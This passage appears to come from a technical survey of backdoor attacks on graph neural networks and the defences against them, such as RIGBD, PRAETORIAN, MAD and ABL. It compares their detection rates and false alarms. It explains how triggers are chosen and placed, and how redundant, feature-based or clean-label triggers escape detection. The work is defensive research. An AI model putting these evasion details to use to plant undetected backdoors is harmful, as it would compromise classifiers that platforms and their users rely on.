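Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, found that GNNs are often under-confident, whereas other modern neural networks are often over-confident. They tested a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on four citation datasets. In most confidence groups, accuracy was higher than confidence, and many correct predictions had low confidence.

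Huang and colleagues found the same in newer measurements, but the size of the error varied with the number of labels, the dataset and the network's design. For a GCN on Cora, the ECE was 13.5% with 20 labelled nodes per class and 9.4% with 60. On Pubmed, the corresponding figures were 5.9% and 4.5%. GCNII, a much deeper network, had an ECE of 35.5% on Cora.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the GCN's under-confidence to weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Small parameters in the final layer keep the class scores close together, which spreads the probability more evenly across classes. When they reduced the penalty on that layer, the GCN became more confident on all four datasets they tested. The defender can therefore change every node's entropy by adjusting a setting unrelated to the attack, so a fixed entropy threshold from one model may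 not suit another.

Under-confidence helps the defender if it makes near-certain predictions rare among clean nodes. Take a graph of 16,000 nodes, 160 of them backdoored, and suppose 90% of the backdoored nodes have a confidence above 0.98:

| Clean nodes above 0.98 | Clean nodes flagged | Backdoored nodes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 158 | 144 | 48% |
| 20% | 3,168 | 144 | 4% |

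The signal from the backdoored nodes is the same in both rows. Only the number of confident clean nodes differs.

A defender can't use the ECE to work out which row applies. It compares confidence with accuracy, whereas the defender needs to know how many clean nodes are at least as confident as the backdoored ones. With two classes, for instance, dividing every node's scores by the same number can change the ECE greatly without changing the order of the nodes by entropy. Calibration studies also focus on test nodes, so their findings are relevant to unlabelled trigger nodes and to triggered nodes that arrive after training, but are of little relevance to target nodes in the training set.

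*Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a GCN was under-confident on Pubmed as a whole, but over-confident in its most confident predictions for the quarter of nodes with the most neighbours. Existing calibration methods raised confidence for these nodes too, which made the over-confidence worse. A defender who calibrates a model before looking for confident nodes could therefore get more false alarms among well-connected clean nodes. UGBA avoids target nodes with many neighbours, so comparing nodes with similar numbers of neighbours might remove some of these false alarms, although nobody appears to have tested this on backdoored graphs.

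### One class with too many confident nodes

Entropy measures how confident a prediction is, but not which class it favours. For example, the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) have the same entropy. The entropy test by Zhao and colleagues does not use the predicted class, although a backdoor should add confident predictions for only one class.

Counting the low-entropy nodes in each class uses this extra information. In the Pubmed experiment, the test deleted about 480 nodes, and the attack involved 160. Suppose the three classes contain 20%, 40% and 40% of the clean nodes, clean nodes are equally likely to have low entropy in every class, and all 160 backdoored nodes are among the 480:

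| Class | Expected without an attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | 96 | 224 |
| Second class | 192 | 128 |
| Third class | 192 | 128 |

The excess in the target class is easy to see, and keeping only the flagged nodes in that class raises precision from 33% to 71%. But 64 of the 224 nodes kept are clean, and the count doesn't show which ones. Yang and colleagues treat the target class, the target nodes and the trigger nodes as three separate things for a defender to identify, and a count like this directly identifies only the target class.

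The count can also point to the wrong class. Some classes are easier to recognise than others, so a clean graph could have a similar excess of confident predictions in its easiest class. A defender without an earlier, clean copy of the graph has no baseline for telling this excess from one caused by a backdoor.

### Low loss during training

The more confident a model is in a labelled node's label, the lower that node's training loss. A defender can therefore look for backdoored nodes during training by finding labelled nodes whose loss falls unusually fast. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence from image classification, uses this idea. It isolates the examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them. This relies on the model learning a simple trigger sooner than the varied content of clean images.

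Pan, Chen and colleagues tested ABL on graphs. The table shows the ASR of each attack, first with no defence and then with ABL.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.8% → 31.4% | 97.4% → 50.7% | 100% → 0% | 92.7% → 45.2% |
| UGBA | 99.6% → 55.1% | 99.5% → 28.8% | 98.8% → 0% | 99.1% → 79.1% |
| DPGBA | 96.6% → 96.9% | 99.0% → 99.7% | 100% → 94.8% | 96.8% → 50.7% |
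| SPEAR | 97.3% → 97.1% | 92.8% → 93.1% | 100% → 20.0% | 96.6% → 95.1% |

ABL works best on Flickr, perhaps because clean nodes there are hard to classify. If the model fits the clean labels poorly, a node with an easily learned trigger has an unusually low loss. However, clean accuracy on Flickr fell by about three to four points. SPEAR's 20% success rate there is an average over five runs, so ABL may have stopped the attack completely in four runs and failed completely in the fifth.

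On Cora, ABL reduced GTA's attack success rate by more than two-thirds but had no effect on DPGBA's. GTA's extreme trigger features are easy to memorise, while DPGBA's in-distribution triggers are harder, so the model may not learn them any faster than it learns ordinary nodes. This doesn't explain why ABL worked better against DPGBA than against UGBA on OGB-arxiv.

ABL and the entropy test examine different nodes, which may explain why ABL failed against DPGBA while the entropy test worked against it on all four datasets. ABL needs labels to compute training losses, so it can only isolate target nodes, whereas the entropy test also covers unlabelled trigger nodes. If DPGBA's trigger nodes have unusually confident predictions but its target nodes look like other labelled members of the class, the entropy test could succeed where ABL fails. The experiments also differ in size, with Pan and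 colleagues using 40 target nodes on Cora and Zhao and colleagues using 10.

CoGBD, the defence by Pan and colleagues, uses reconstruction errors to find suspicious labelled nodes, then subtracts their loss from the training objective to lower the model's confidence in their labels. It doesn't rely on those nodes having a low loss beforehand, so it can also work on attacks that ABL misses.

### Starting from uncertain nodes

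An attacker can use uncertainty to choose the target nodes. Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, describe a clean-label, feature-based attack called CGBA, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. If the model is already sure of a target node's class, it has little reason to learn the trigger. CGBA therefore trains a surrogate model and gives each node in the target class the score

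−(confidence + β · number of neighbours)

where confidence is the surrogate's probability for the target class and β is 0.01. It chooses the nodes with the highest scores. A node with a confidence of 0.45 and five neighbours scores −0.50, so CGBA would prefer it to a node with a confidence of 0.95 and two neighbours, which scores −0.97. The second term favours nodes with few neighbours, as UGBA does.

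CGBA then uses an explanation tool to find the features that matter most for the chosen nodes, and puts the same trigger values into 5% of each node's features. It trains these values to raise the target-class probability, with two penalties that keep each node similar to its neighbours and to its original version.

Against a GCN, CGBA succeeded on 98.9% of triggered nodes in Cora with 2% of the training set poisoned, and on 96.7% in Pubmed with 1% poisoned. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. When Xia and colleagues cut the number of poisoned nodes to a third, poisoning uncertain nodes worked much better than poisoning randomly chosen ones.

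A defender who looks for confident predictions has to judge target nodes by their confidence after the attack, because the defender has no clean copy of the graph that would show the original values. A rise from 0.45 to 0.90 would be large, but 0.90 could be ordinary for the target class. However, CGBA sets no upper limit on confidence, so some target nodes could end up far above the normal range. Xia and colleagues don't report the target nodes' confidence after the attack. The defences they tested look for dissimilar neighbours rather than confident predictions. Prune lowered the ASR only from 98.9% to 97.3% on Cora, averaged over four types of GNN.

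### Changing confidence without changing the class

None of these attacks deliberately keeps confidence low, but a different kind of attack can raise or lower a trained model's confidence about a node without changing the predicted class. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by changing the graph's edges, assuming that the attacker has full access to the model. In one of their examples, a fraudster adds links to both fraudulent and legitimate users, which lowers the model's confidence that the fraudster's account is fraudulent from 99% to 60%.

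Even a simple version of the attack raised confidence to nearly 100%, but lowering confidence was harder. To lower it, Dang and colleagues move all the class probabilities towards an even spread. Shrinking only the gap between the two most likely classes is riskier, because a single edge can then put the second class ahead and change the prediction. If an edit does change the predicted class, their method switches to restoring it. The method also favours edges that are unlikely to change the prediction, and explores several sequences of edits at once. The attack substantially increased the ECE while preserving accuracy.

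A backdoor attacker could borrow the idea by training triggers to reach only a moderate target-class probability. With three classes, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give the same prediction as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, but the entropy is 0.80 instead of 0.11. But the attacker has less control than Dang and colleagues assume, because the defender trains the final model. Training on the planted labels would keep raising that model's confidence on the target nodes, even if the attacker had stopped at 70% on the surrogate.

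## Predictions that change when edges or neighbours are removed

A defender can also remove edges or neighbours from the graph and check whether a prediction changes. In a dirty-label attack, a target node's own features and real neighbours mostly point to its true class, and only the trigger points to the target class, so removing the trigger should switch the prediction back. A clean node usually has several neighbours that support the same class, so losing one of them should make little difference. The test doesn't require the trigger to look unusual, so it could also catch in-distribution triggers such as DPGBA's.

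Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called RIGBD, short for Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense.

### Removing one edge at a time

They attacked OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers and trained a two-layer GCN on the poisoned graph. For every node, they removed each neighbour in turn and measured how much the node's prediction changed. Removing the edge to a trigger changed the prediction much more than removing a clean edge. They found the same on Cora with 40 triggers and on Pubmed with 160.

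The test stopped working when two edges joined each trigger to its target node. Most trigger edges then had about as little effect as clean ones. The averaging example from the first section shows why. The target node and its four real neighbours each score −1, and a positive average means the target class:

| Trigger nodes linked to the target node | Average | After removing one trigger edge | After removing all trigger edges |
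|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a score of 6 | 0.17 | −1 | −1 |
| Two, with a score of 6 each | 1 | 0.17 | −1 |

With two trigger nodes, either one is enough to keep the prediction in the target class, so removing a single edge never flips it.

Testing edges individually is also slow, because the defender must recompute a node's prediction once for each neighbour. On OGB-arxiv this took 43 seconds, while ten rounds of the method that Zhang and colleagues chose instead took 0.09 seconds.

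### Dropping edges at random

RIGBD removes many edges at once:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph and record the predicted probabilities p(i) for each labelled node i.
2. Delete each edge in the graph with probability β, and record the new probabilities p(i, k).
3. Restore the graph and repeat step 2 until there have been K rounds.

The main experiments used β = 0.5 and K = 20. A node's score is the total change in its prediction,

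s(i) = Σ KL( p(i), p(i, k) ), summed over the K rounds

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) ), summed over all classes c

The divergence between the predictions before and after dropping edges is zero if nothing changes, and large if a class that was likely becomes unlikely. If the prediction changes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the divergence is 2.85. A change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) gives 0.04. Zhang and colleagues call the total the prediction variance, although it isn't a variance in the statistical sense.

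Each round of random dropping has probability β^m of removing all m edges between a trigger and its target node, so the defender can expect K · β^m such rounds. With the settings above, that means 10 rounds for one edge and 5 for two. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that most target nodes still had high scores when two edges joined them to the trigger.

### Ignoring the node's own features

The GNN that RIGBD uses for detection is a normal GCN, except that in each layer a node receives its neighbours' vectors but not its own.

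When testing how predictions change as edges are dropped, the defender can leave out each node's own features, because dropping edges would otherwise give them more weight. With four neighbours and a plain average, a node's own features make up 20% of the result, which rises to 33% if two edges are dropped. In a citation network, a clean paper with an unusual vocabulary for its field could then change class even though no trigger was involved. In a two-layer network, some of the node's own features still return through its neighbours, because the first layer passes them out and the second passes them back. Own features are useful for classification, so the defender can include them again when training the final model.

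### What the theorem says about clean nodes

Zhang and colleagues state in their first theorem that, for a clean node, random dropping does not change the expected output of one of these modified layers before the nonlinear step, whatever the value of β. Each neighbour's expected contribution is multiplied by 1 − β, but so is the expected number of neighbours, and the two effects cancel. For a GCN this result is approximate, because the proof replaces the random number of remaining neighbours with its expected value.

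An unchanged average doesn't mean that an individual node's prediction is stable. Suppose a clean node has two neighbours, with scores of 4 and −2, so its average is 1. With β = 0.5, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Edges removed | Node's average |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| The edge to the neighbour with 4 | −2 |
| The edge to the neighbour with −2 | 4 |
| Both (RIGBD then restores them) | 1 |

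The mean of the four outcomes is 1, as the theorem predicts, but the node changes class in a quarter of the rounds. These changes can't cancel out in the node's score, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative.

The cancellation also applies to target nodes, since it doesn't depend on the neighbours' features. Zhang and colleagues accept that target nodes' embeddings are also stable in this sense. They attribute target nodes' high scores to the final classifier, whose output depends strongly on whether the trigger is present. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the score separates target nodes from clean ones, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

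A second theorem limits how far a clean node's embedding is likely to move in a single round. The limit gets tighter as the number of remaining neighbours grows, but it is very loose for ordinary nodes. With 128 features, as in OGB-arxiv, each assumed to lie between −1 and 1, and a layer that doesn't stretch vectors, a node would need at least 57 remaining neighbours before the theorem put any limit on the chance of a movement of length 5. That is almost half the maximum length of a feature vector. The average paper in OGB-arxiv has about 14 neighbours before any are dropped.

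### Scores of nodes with few neighbours

Clean nodes with few neighbours are the most likely to cause false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues measured them separately, using UGBA triggers and ten rounds of dropping. In the last three graphs in the table, linked nodes often belong to different classes.

| Dataset | Target nodes | Clean, 1 neighbour | Clean, 2 neighbours | Clean, 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
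| Cora | 12.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Pubmed | 10.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Flickr | 2.56 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| OGB-arxiv | 10.67 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Wisconsin | 6.08 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| Cornell | 5.16 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Texas | 4.10 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 |

On Cora, target nodes scored 19 times as high as clean nodes with two neighbours, but on Texas they scored less than three times as high. If a node's neighbours point to different classes, removing one of them affects the node's prediction more.

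In every dataset, nodes with two neighbours had higher scores than nodes with one. This is probably because RIGBD restores a node's edges if the node has lost all of them. A node with one neighbour therefore always keeps that neighbour, and its prediction can change only when edges further away are removed.

### How many target nodes RIGBD finds

RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then goes down the list until it reaches two consecutive nodes with labels other than the target class, and flags the nodes above them. The table gives the recall and precision that Zhang and colleagues measured for target nodes.

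| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 91% / 94% | 82% / 91% | 70% / 98% | 85% / 90% |
| UGBA | 97% / 100% | 89% / 97% | 99% / 97% | 96% / 96% |
| DPGBA | 100% / 100% | 85% / 91% | 98% / 100% | 91% / 94% |

In every test, at least 90% of the nodes that RIGBD flags are backdoored. RIGBD also does well against DPGBA, an attack whose triggers get past outlier detection. In the SPEAR experiment on OGB-arxiv, however, most of the nodes that CoGBD flagged were clean.

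Results varied more on the graphs where neighbouring nodes often have different labels. With 20 DPGBA target nodes, recall and precision were 90% and 95% on Wisconsin, 70% and 100% on Cornell, and 80% and 70% on Texas.

Recall depends on whether random edge dropping removes the trigger's edges at least once. Zhang and colleagues also tested a very weak setting on OGB-arxiv, dropping each edge with probability β = 0.1 in only two rounds, and found 17.4% of DPGBA's target nodes. This is close to the 19% probability (1 − 0.9²) that a single trigger edge is dropped at least once.

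### Hiding a node and watching its neighbours

RIGBD's score identifies target nodes, because their predictions are the ones that change. PRAETORIAN's second score, which Yang and colleagues call external influence, reverses the test to find trigger nodes. It hides one node's features, reruns the model and measures how much the predictions of that node's neighbours change:

S(i) = average over the neighbours j of node i of [ KL( y(j), y′(j) ) + JS( y(j), y′(j) ) ]

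Here y(j) and y′(j) are neighbour j's predicted probabilities before and after node i is hidden, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded, symmetric variant of KL divergence. A trigger node should score highly because hiding it changes the target node's prediction.

Yang and colleagues ran PRAETORIAN with this score alone, without the internal-correlation score that measures how easily the model can reconstruct a node from its surroundings. It found these shares of the trigger nodes:

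| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 42% | 6% | 55% | 0% |
| GTA | 86% | 73% | 72% | 89% |
| UGBA | 90% | 92% | 99% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 77% | 1% | 66% | 0% |

GTA was the hardest attack to detect with the internal-correlation score, but external influence detected most of its trigger nodes, and GTA's attack success rate fell below 0.5% on all four datasets. On OGB-arxiv, however, external influence detected none of DPGBA's trigger nodes, and that attack still succeeded 93% of the time.

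Yang and colleagues attribute this to the density of DPGBA's triggers. The trigger nodes all link to each other, and on OGB-arxiv all three also link to the target node. If the defender hides one, the other two still have their effect. In the averaging example, three trigger nodes with scores of 3 give the target node an average of 0.5. Setting one of those scores to zero lowers the average to 0.125, and the model still predicts the target class. The target node is also only one of each trigger node's three neighbours, so any change in its prediction counts for less in the formula.

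The zero for UGBA on OGB-arxiv is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues describe UGBA's triggers on this dataset as single nodes, but hiding that node should remove the trigger's whole effect. Either these triggers had more than one active node, or the model assigned the target nodes to the target class for some other reason.

Yang and colleagues also compared this score with each trigger node's individual effect, using the same triggers as in their test of the internal-correlation score. The rank correlation was 0.66, so the score is a reasonable measure of individual influence. However, a trigger can work even if each node has little influence by itself, provided the nodes act together.

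Hiding nodes one at a time is slow. Computing both of PRAETORIAN's scores on OGB-arxiv took 26 minutes. A faster version checks fewer nodes and recomputes only the part of the graph that each hidden node can affect, cutting detection time to 5% of the original.

### Searching for the smallest change

Both methods remove edges or neighbours without knowing where the trigger is. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the smallest change to the graph that flips a prediction, called a counterfactual explanation. It trains a model to add random noise to the graph's edges and then turn the noisy graph into one that stays close to the original but gets a different prediction. DMGNN treats the part of the graph whose change flips the prediction as the probable trigger and deletes it.

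This reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to 2.5% or less on all four standard datasets. Without the part of the training objective that rewards a changed prediction, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 72%. Sui and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted nodes were trigger nodes. A small change can also flip the prediction for a clean node near the boundary between two classes, so finding such a change doesn't prove that a trigger is present.

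### Triggers that have no edges

A feature-based attack gives the defender no trigger edge to remove. Pan and colleagues repeated the single-edge experiment on SPEAR and found that the predictions of target nodes changed about as much as those of clean nodes. RIGBD consequently did little to stop the attack:

| SPEAR's ASR | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
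| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 99.99% | 96.6% |

In the same tests, RIGBD kept the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 14% on every dataset.

Dropping edges can even strengthen a feature-based trigger. Suppose the attacker raises a target node's own score to 5, while its four neighbours stay at −1. The average of the five scores is 0.2, and removing one neighbour raises it to 0.5, which makes the prediction harder to change. Another problem is that RIGBD's modified layers leave out the node's own features, where SPEAR puts its trigger.

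Zhang and colleagues designed RIGBD only for dirty-label attacks that attach triggers, which they consider more practical than editing features. PRAETORIAN's external-influence score would probably miss SPEAR too, because hiding a target node's features mainly changes that node's own prediction, and the score only measures effects on its neighbours. Yang and colleagues did not test a feature-based attack.

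### Redundant triggers and small attacks

Random dropping works against triggers with two edges, but its advantage shrinks with each additional edge. With 20 rounds and β = 0.5, it removes all the edges of a three-edge trigger together in 2.5 rounds on average, and there is a 7% chance that this never happens. With five edges, that chance rises to 53%. Removing only some of the trigger edges may not flip the prediction. A higher β would remove more trigger edges, but also more of the clean neighbours that keep ordinary predictions stable.

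The number of edges that attach a trigger can differ between experiments with the same attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests on OGB-arxiv, DPGBA attached its triggers by three edges. Most triggers in Zhang and colleagues' tests seem to have had only one, because recall with weak dropping was 17.4%, and three edges would all have been dropped together in only 0.2% of cases. This difference may partly explain why the two groups report very different success rates for DPGBA under RIGBD.

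Yang and colleagues also found that RIGBD can fail against small attacks. When they reduced the number of UGBA target nodes from 40 to 10, the ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. They also lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so the number of target nodes may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues had better results with 10 DPGBA target nodes on Cora, where recall and precision were both 90%. RIGBD is still more prone to error against a small attack because it takes the target class from the single top-ranked node. When few target nodes rank near the top, an unstable clean node is more likely to rank first and give the wrong class.

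### Target nodes that already belong to the target class

Removing a trigger can change the prediction only if the remaining evidence favours a different class. If a target node and its four neighbours all score +1, adding a trigger node with a score of 6 raises the average from 1 to 1.83. Removing the trigger returns the average to 1, but the predicted class is the same throughout.

This is normal in a clean-label attack. Yang and colleagues built a clean-label version of DPGBA with one trigger node for each of 10 target nodes on Cora. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes, even with both of its scores. It found 84% in a similar version of UGBA, so clean labels don't always hide the trigger. Yang and colleagues think this is because UGBA's trigger nodes, although they resemble their target nodes, still differ from clean nodes in overall distribution.

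The problem can also affect dirty-label attacks if some of the nodes the attacker picks already belong to the target class. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason the complete PRAETORIAN found only 70% of SBA's trigger nodes and 76% of GTA's on Pubmed.

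## From suspicious scores to flagged nodes: thresholds, false alarms and combined detectors

The signals described so far give each node or edge a score, but a defender still has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the nodes beyond it. These choices can matter as much as the scores. On Pubmed, Yang and colleagues used the same scores with two cut-off rules, and the average attack success rate was 66% with one and 1% with the other.

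### Deleting whatever fails any test

MAD, the detector that Zhao and colleagues present in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, deletes every node that has either widely spread feature values or low-entropy predictions, along with the node's edges. It also deletes every edge that joins nodes with distant embeddings.

Each test removes the most extreme 3% on Cora and Pubmed, and 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The table gives the ASR first with no defence and then with MAD, averaged over the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE network designs.

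| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.8% → 3.8% | 90.9% → 0.7% | 88.5% → 0% | 93.5% → 0% |
| UGBA | 96.7% → 2.1% | 89.0% → 0.8% | 95.4% → 0% | 98.4% → 0% |
| DPGBA | 97.7% → 0.5% | 91.9% → 0.7% | 96.4% → 0% | 93.9% → 0.01% |
| UGBA (clean-label) | 86.1% → 3.8% | 82.5% → 0.3% | 99.6% → 0% | 78.6% → 0.3% |

In the same tests, the outlier detector OD beat MAD against GTA and UGBA on Cora and Pubmed, keeping the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 0.04%. But OD left DPGBA's ASR above 91% on every dataset, while the highest with MAD was 0.68%. MAD's main advantage over OD is therefore against in-distribution triggers such as DPGBA's.

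MAD lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in the worst case, the clean-label attack on OGB-arxiv, and by less than one point everywhere else. Under UGBA and DPGBA on Flickr, accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without MAD, even though the defence deletes more than 700 nodes.

The three tests are partly redundant, since each worked well alone against DPGBA. It isn't clear which of them stops GTA or UGBA, because Zhao and colleagues tested them separately only on DPGBA.

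They also varied the size of the DPGBA attack on Pubmed, from 20 to 60 target nodes and from one to five nodes per trigger. MAD kept the ASR at or below 1.3% throughout. However, the largest attack had only 200 trigger nodes, and each of MAD's node tests deletes more than twice that many nodes on Pubmed, so no attack came close to being too large for the cut-off.

### How many deleted nodes can be trigger nodes

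Zhao and colleagues don't report precision or recall, but the cut-offs limit how high precision can be. On Pubmed, each node test deletes 477 nodes, and the graph contains only 120 trigger nodes, so one test's precision can't exceed about 25%. The table gives the limit for each dataset, assuming three trigger nodes per target node.

| Dataset | Nodes one test deletes | Trigger nodes in the graph | Highest possible precision |
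|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66 | 30 | 45% |
| Pubmed | 477 | 120 | 25% |
| Flickr | 716 | 240 | 34% |
| OGB-arxiv | 1,360 | 480 | 35% |

The real precision is lower if the test misses any trigger nodes.

Combining tests the way MAD does finds more trigger nodes but also deletes more clean ones. Suppose that on Pubmed, each node test flags 80% of trigger nodes and 3% of clean nodes, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently:

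| Rule | Trigger nodes flagged | Clean nodes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one particular test | 96 | 472 | 17% |
| Fails at least one of the two | 115 | 930 | 11% |
| Fails both | 77 | 14 | 85% |

The trade-off remains even though real tests aren't independent. Large feature values, for example, also tend to make predictions more confident. To avoid being flagged, a trigger node has to look normal in every test under MAD's rule, but in only one test under the strictest rule.

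A low ASR is therefore not evidence that MAD identifies trigger nodes accurately. MAD could delete every trigger node on Pubmed even if three-quarters of the nodes it deletes are clean. Deleting clean nodes does little harm if the only aim is to train a classifier, because the remaining nodes contain much the same information. The same errors would do much more harm if the platform suspended every flagged account.

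A fixed share can also be too small. Zhang et al. and Pan et al. both use 40 target nodes on Cora, which means 120 trigger nodes if each trigger has three. A 3% cut-off flags 69 nodes in a training graph of about 2,290, so a single test can find at most 57% of the trigger nodes, even if they all score higher than every other node.

### Looking for a gap in the scores

Yang and colleagues' defence, PRAETORIAN, doesn't fix the number of flagged nodes in advance. To show why, they replaced its selection rule with one that flags a fixed share of nodes as trigger nodes and treats the nodes attached to them as target nodes. The table shows averages over four attacks on Pubmed.

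| Rule | Trigger precision | Trigger recall | Target precision | Target recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 35.2% | 91.3% | 19.4% | 97.3% | 65.8% |
| Top 3% | 12.3% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Top 10% | 3.9% | 98.9% | 2.3% | 99.4% | 40.6% |
| PRAETORIAN's own rule | 95.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 1.0% |

The top 3% contained almost all the trigger nodes, but about seven of every eight flagged nodes were not trigger nodes. Precision was even lower for target nodes, because when the rule mistakes a clean node for a trigger node, it also flags that node's neighbours as targets.

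PRAETORIAN's own rule works as follows:

1. Make a trial selection with each of the two scores, internal correlation and external influence. Multiply the number of target nodes each score finds by the number of trigger nodes it finds, use the result as that score's weight, and add the weighted scores.
2. Spread the combined scores along the edges, so that a trigger node's high score reaches the target node it is attached to.
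3. Rank the labelled nodes by the result. Within the top 10%, find the largest gap between two neighbouring scores and keep the nodes above it.
4. Group these nodes by label and discard any group with fewer than five nodes. If no group is left, flag nothing.
5. If one label is left, go down the ranking from the top and collect the nodes with that label, stopping when three nodes in a row have other labels. These are the suspected target nodes.
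6. Search the neighbourhood of the suspected target nodes. Flag any other node whose score is at least as high as the lowest score among them as a trigger node.

Suppose the highest scores are 9.1, 8.8, 8.7, 8.3, 8.1, 7.9, 2.2 and 2.0. The largest gap is between 7.9 and 2.2, so the rule keeps the top six nodes. If five of them are labeled "genuine" and one is labeled "malicious", only the "genuine" group is large enough, so "genuine" becomes the suspected target class. The final pass down the ranking can still add "genuine" nodes from below the gap.

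The weights in step 1 let PRAETORIAN ignore a score that flags no nodes. When Yang and colleagues gave both scores equal weight on Pubmed, trigger recall fell from 100% to 45% for DPGBA and from 70% to 21% for SBA, but rose slightly for UGBA. However, the weights depend on how many nodes each score flags, not on how many of those nodes are backdoored, so a score that flagged hundreds of clean nodes would get a very large weight.

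Averaged over four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN detected target nodes with 98.5% precision and 94.6% recall, and trigger nodes with 98.6% precision and 91.2% recall. These results depend partly on the network inside the detector, normally a GAT. Replacing it with a GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, reduced precision against DPGBA on Cora to about 69% for both kinds of node. Replacing it with a GCN reduced trigger recall against SBA on Cora from 84% to 34% and raised the ASR from 0.1% to 9.3%.

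The minimum of five nodes per label is a compromise. With a minimum of one, stray clean nodes could form their own groups, and average trigger recall on Cora fell from 92% to 80%. Raising the minimum to 10, the number of target nodes in those experiments, increased the average ASR from 0.4% to 22% because PRAETORIAN sometimes detected no attack. A minimum of 11 increased it to 46%. On OGB-arxiv, with 565 target nodes, a minimum of 100 would still have been low enough. Defenders don't know the size of the attack, so they have to guess the smallest one worth stopping when they set the minimum.

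### False alarms on graphs without an attack

A rule that always flags the top 3% of nodes will do so even when nobody has attacked the graph. On a clean copy of Pubmed's training graph, that would be about 470 false alarms. Every ranking also has a largest gap, so PRAETORIAN relies on its minimum group size to recognise a clean graph.

Yang and colleagues ran PRAETORIAN five times on each of the four original graphs. It flagged nothing on Cora or Flickr, and an average of 2.2 nodes on Pubmed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv. The median was zero on every dataset, so at most two of the five runs on any graph produced false alarms. The internal-correlation score produced 10 of the 11 false alarms on Pubmed.

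PRAETORIAN also raised no false alarms in two tests on clean nodes that might be expected to look suspicious. It flagged none of the 100 best-connected nodes on Cora or Pubmed, and it flagged nothing when the features of a whole community of papers in Cora were shifted by up to eight standard deviations. The second result is plausible for a detector that compares nodes with their surroundings, since nodes that shift together still resemble each other.

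RIGBD, the edge-dropping defence by Zhang and colleagues, has no minimum score for flagging a node. It takes the label of the top-ranked node as the target class and goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, so it always flags at least one node. On a clean graph it should flag few others. If the labels are in random order and all classes are equally common, it flags an average of 2.75 nodes with three classes and about 1.5 with seven.

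These defences have little effect on accuracy when there is no attack. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with an undefended model.

| Defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD | −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| CoGBD | −0.37 | −0.84 | −0.44 | +0.26 |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

CoGBD, the reconstruction-based defence by Pan and colleagues, flags 3% of nodes by default, whether or not there is an attack. Its accuracy is still close to that of the other defences, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean a defence raises few false alarms.

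### The same defence in different papers

Published results for the same defence against the same attack can differ greatly. The table shows the ASR that four groups reported under each defence. Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Defence, attack and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OD against GTA on Cora | 0.04% | 0.04% | 59.56% | 98.49% |
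| OD against UGBA on Pubmed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 23.45% | 52.33% |
| Prune against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv | 90.47% | 88.90% | 0.16% | 90.86% |
| RIGBD against GTA on OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 6.50% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| RIGBD against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 11.40% | 0.02% | 61.48% |

Differences in the number of target nodes can't explain most of this variation. Zhao's and Yang's groups both used 10 target nodes on Cora, yet their results for OD against GTA are at opposite extremes. On OGB-arxiv, every group except Zhao's used 565.

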